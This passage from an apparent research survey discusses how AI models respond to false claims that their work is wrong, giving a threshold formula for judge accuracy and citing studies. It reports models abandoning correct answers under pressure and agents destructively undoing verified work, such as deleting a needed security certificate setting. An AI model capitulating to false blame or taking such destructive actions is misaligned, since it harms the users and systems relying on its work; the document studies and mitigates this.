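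The experiment does not show how much the findings contributed, because one of the three extra answers starts from scratch and the two methods choose winners differently. A test of the findings would tell the model only that the first answers had failed, then have it write the same number of new ones.

### When a model acts on a false finding

A false alarm wastes a human reviewer's time, but it may lead a model to change correct work. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured this by telling a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. Three versions of the model abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones.

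Such figures determine how accurate a judge has to be before its rejections do more good than harm. If revision repairs a share g of wrong answers and ruins a share h of correct ones, it helps on balance only if the share of rejections that are justified exceeds:

h / (g + h)

For the chemistry model, about 80% of rejections would have to be justified. In Farrag's study, the code fixes repaired 93% of buggy programs and spoiled 29% of correct ones, so about 24% of rejections would have to be justified. With the strictest tests, the repair rate was 85%, which raises that share only to 25%.

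Farrag's judges exceed that threshold even when only 10% of programs are buggy, because about 65% of their rejections are then justified. The chemistry model would need a higher percentage. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the feedback format explains at most part of the difference between them. The formula also gives equal weight to ruining a correct answer and failing to repair a wrong one, but breaking a working program often does more harm.

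Telling a model that its answer is wrong may do more harm than criticising its reasoning. In a test in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned four of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" It abandoned none when given a critique of its reasoning that did not say the answer was wrong. The true rates are very uncertain with only 20 cases, but a developer could try passing on a judge's findings without its verdict.

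The damage can be greater when a model controls real systems. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed AI agents for faults in correct work. The agents could find evidence supporting the work but could not access the facts that would settle the matter. The agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 60% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the setting for secure connections but deleted it anyway, which cut off those connections.

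Mao and colleagues then told agents to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing any verified work. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this cut the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. Blocking destructive actions whenever the agent seemed to have accepted false blame or ignored the evidence cut it to 11%. Every accusation in the test was false, so the results don't show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from making a needed correction.
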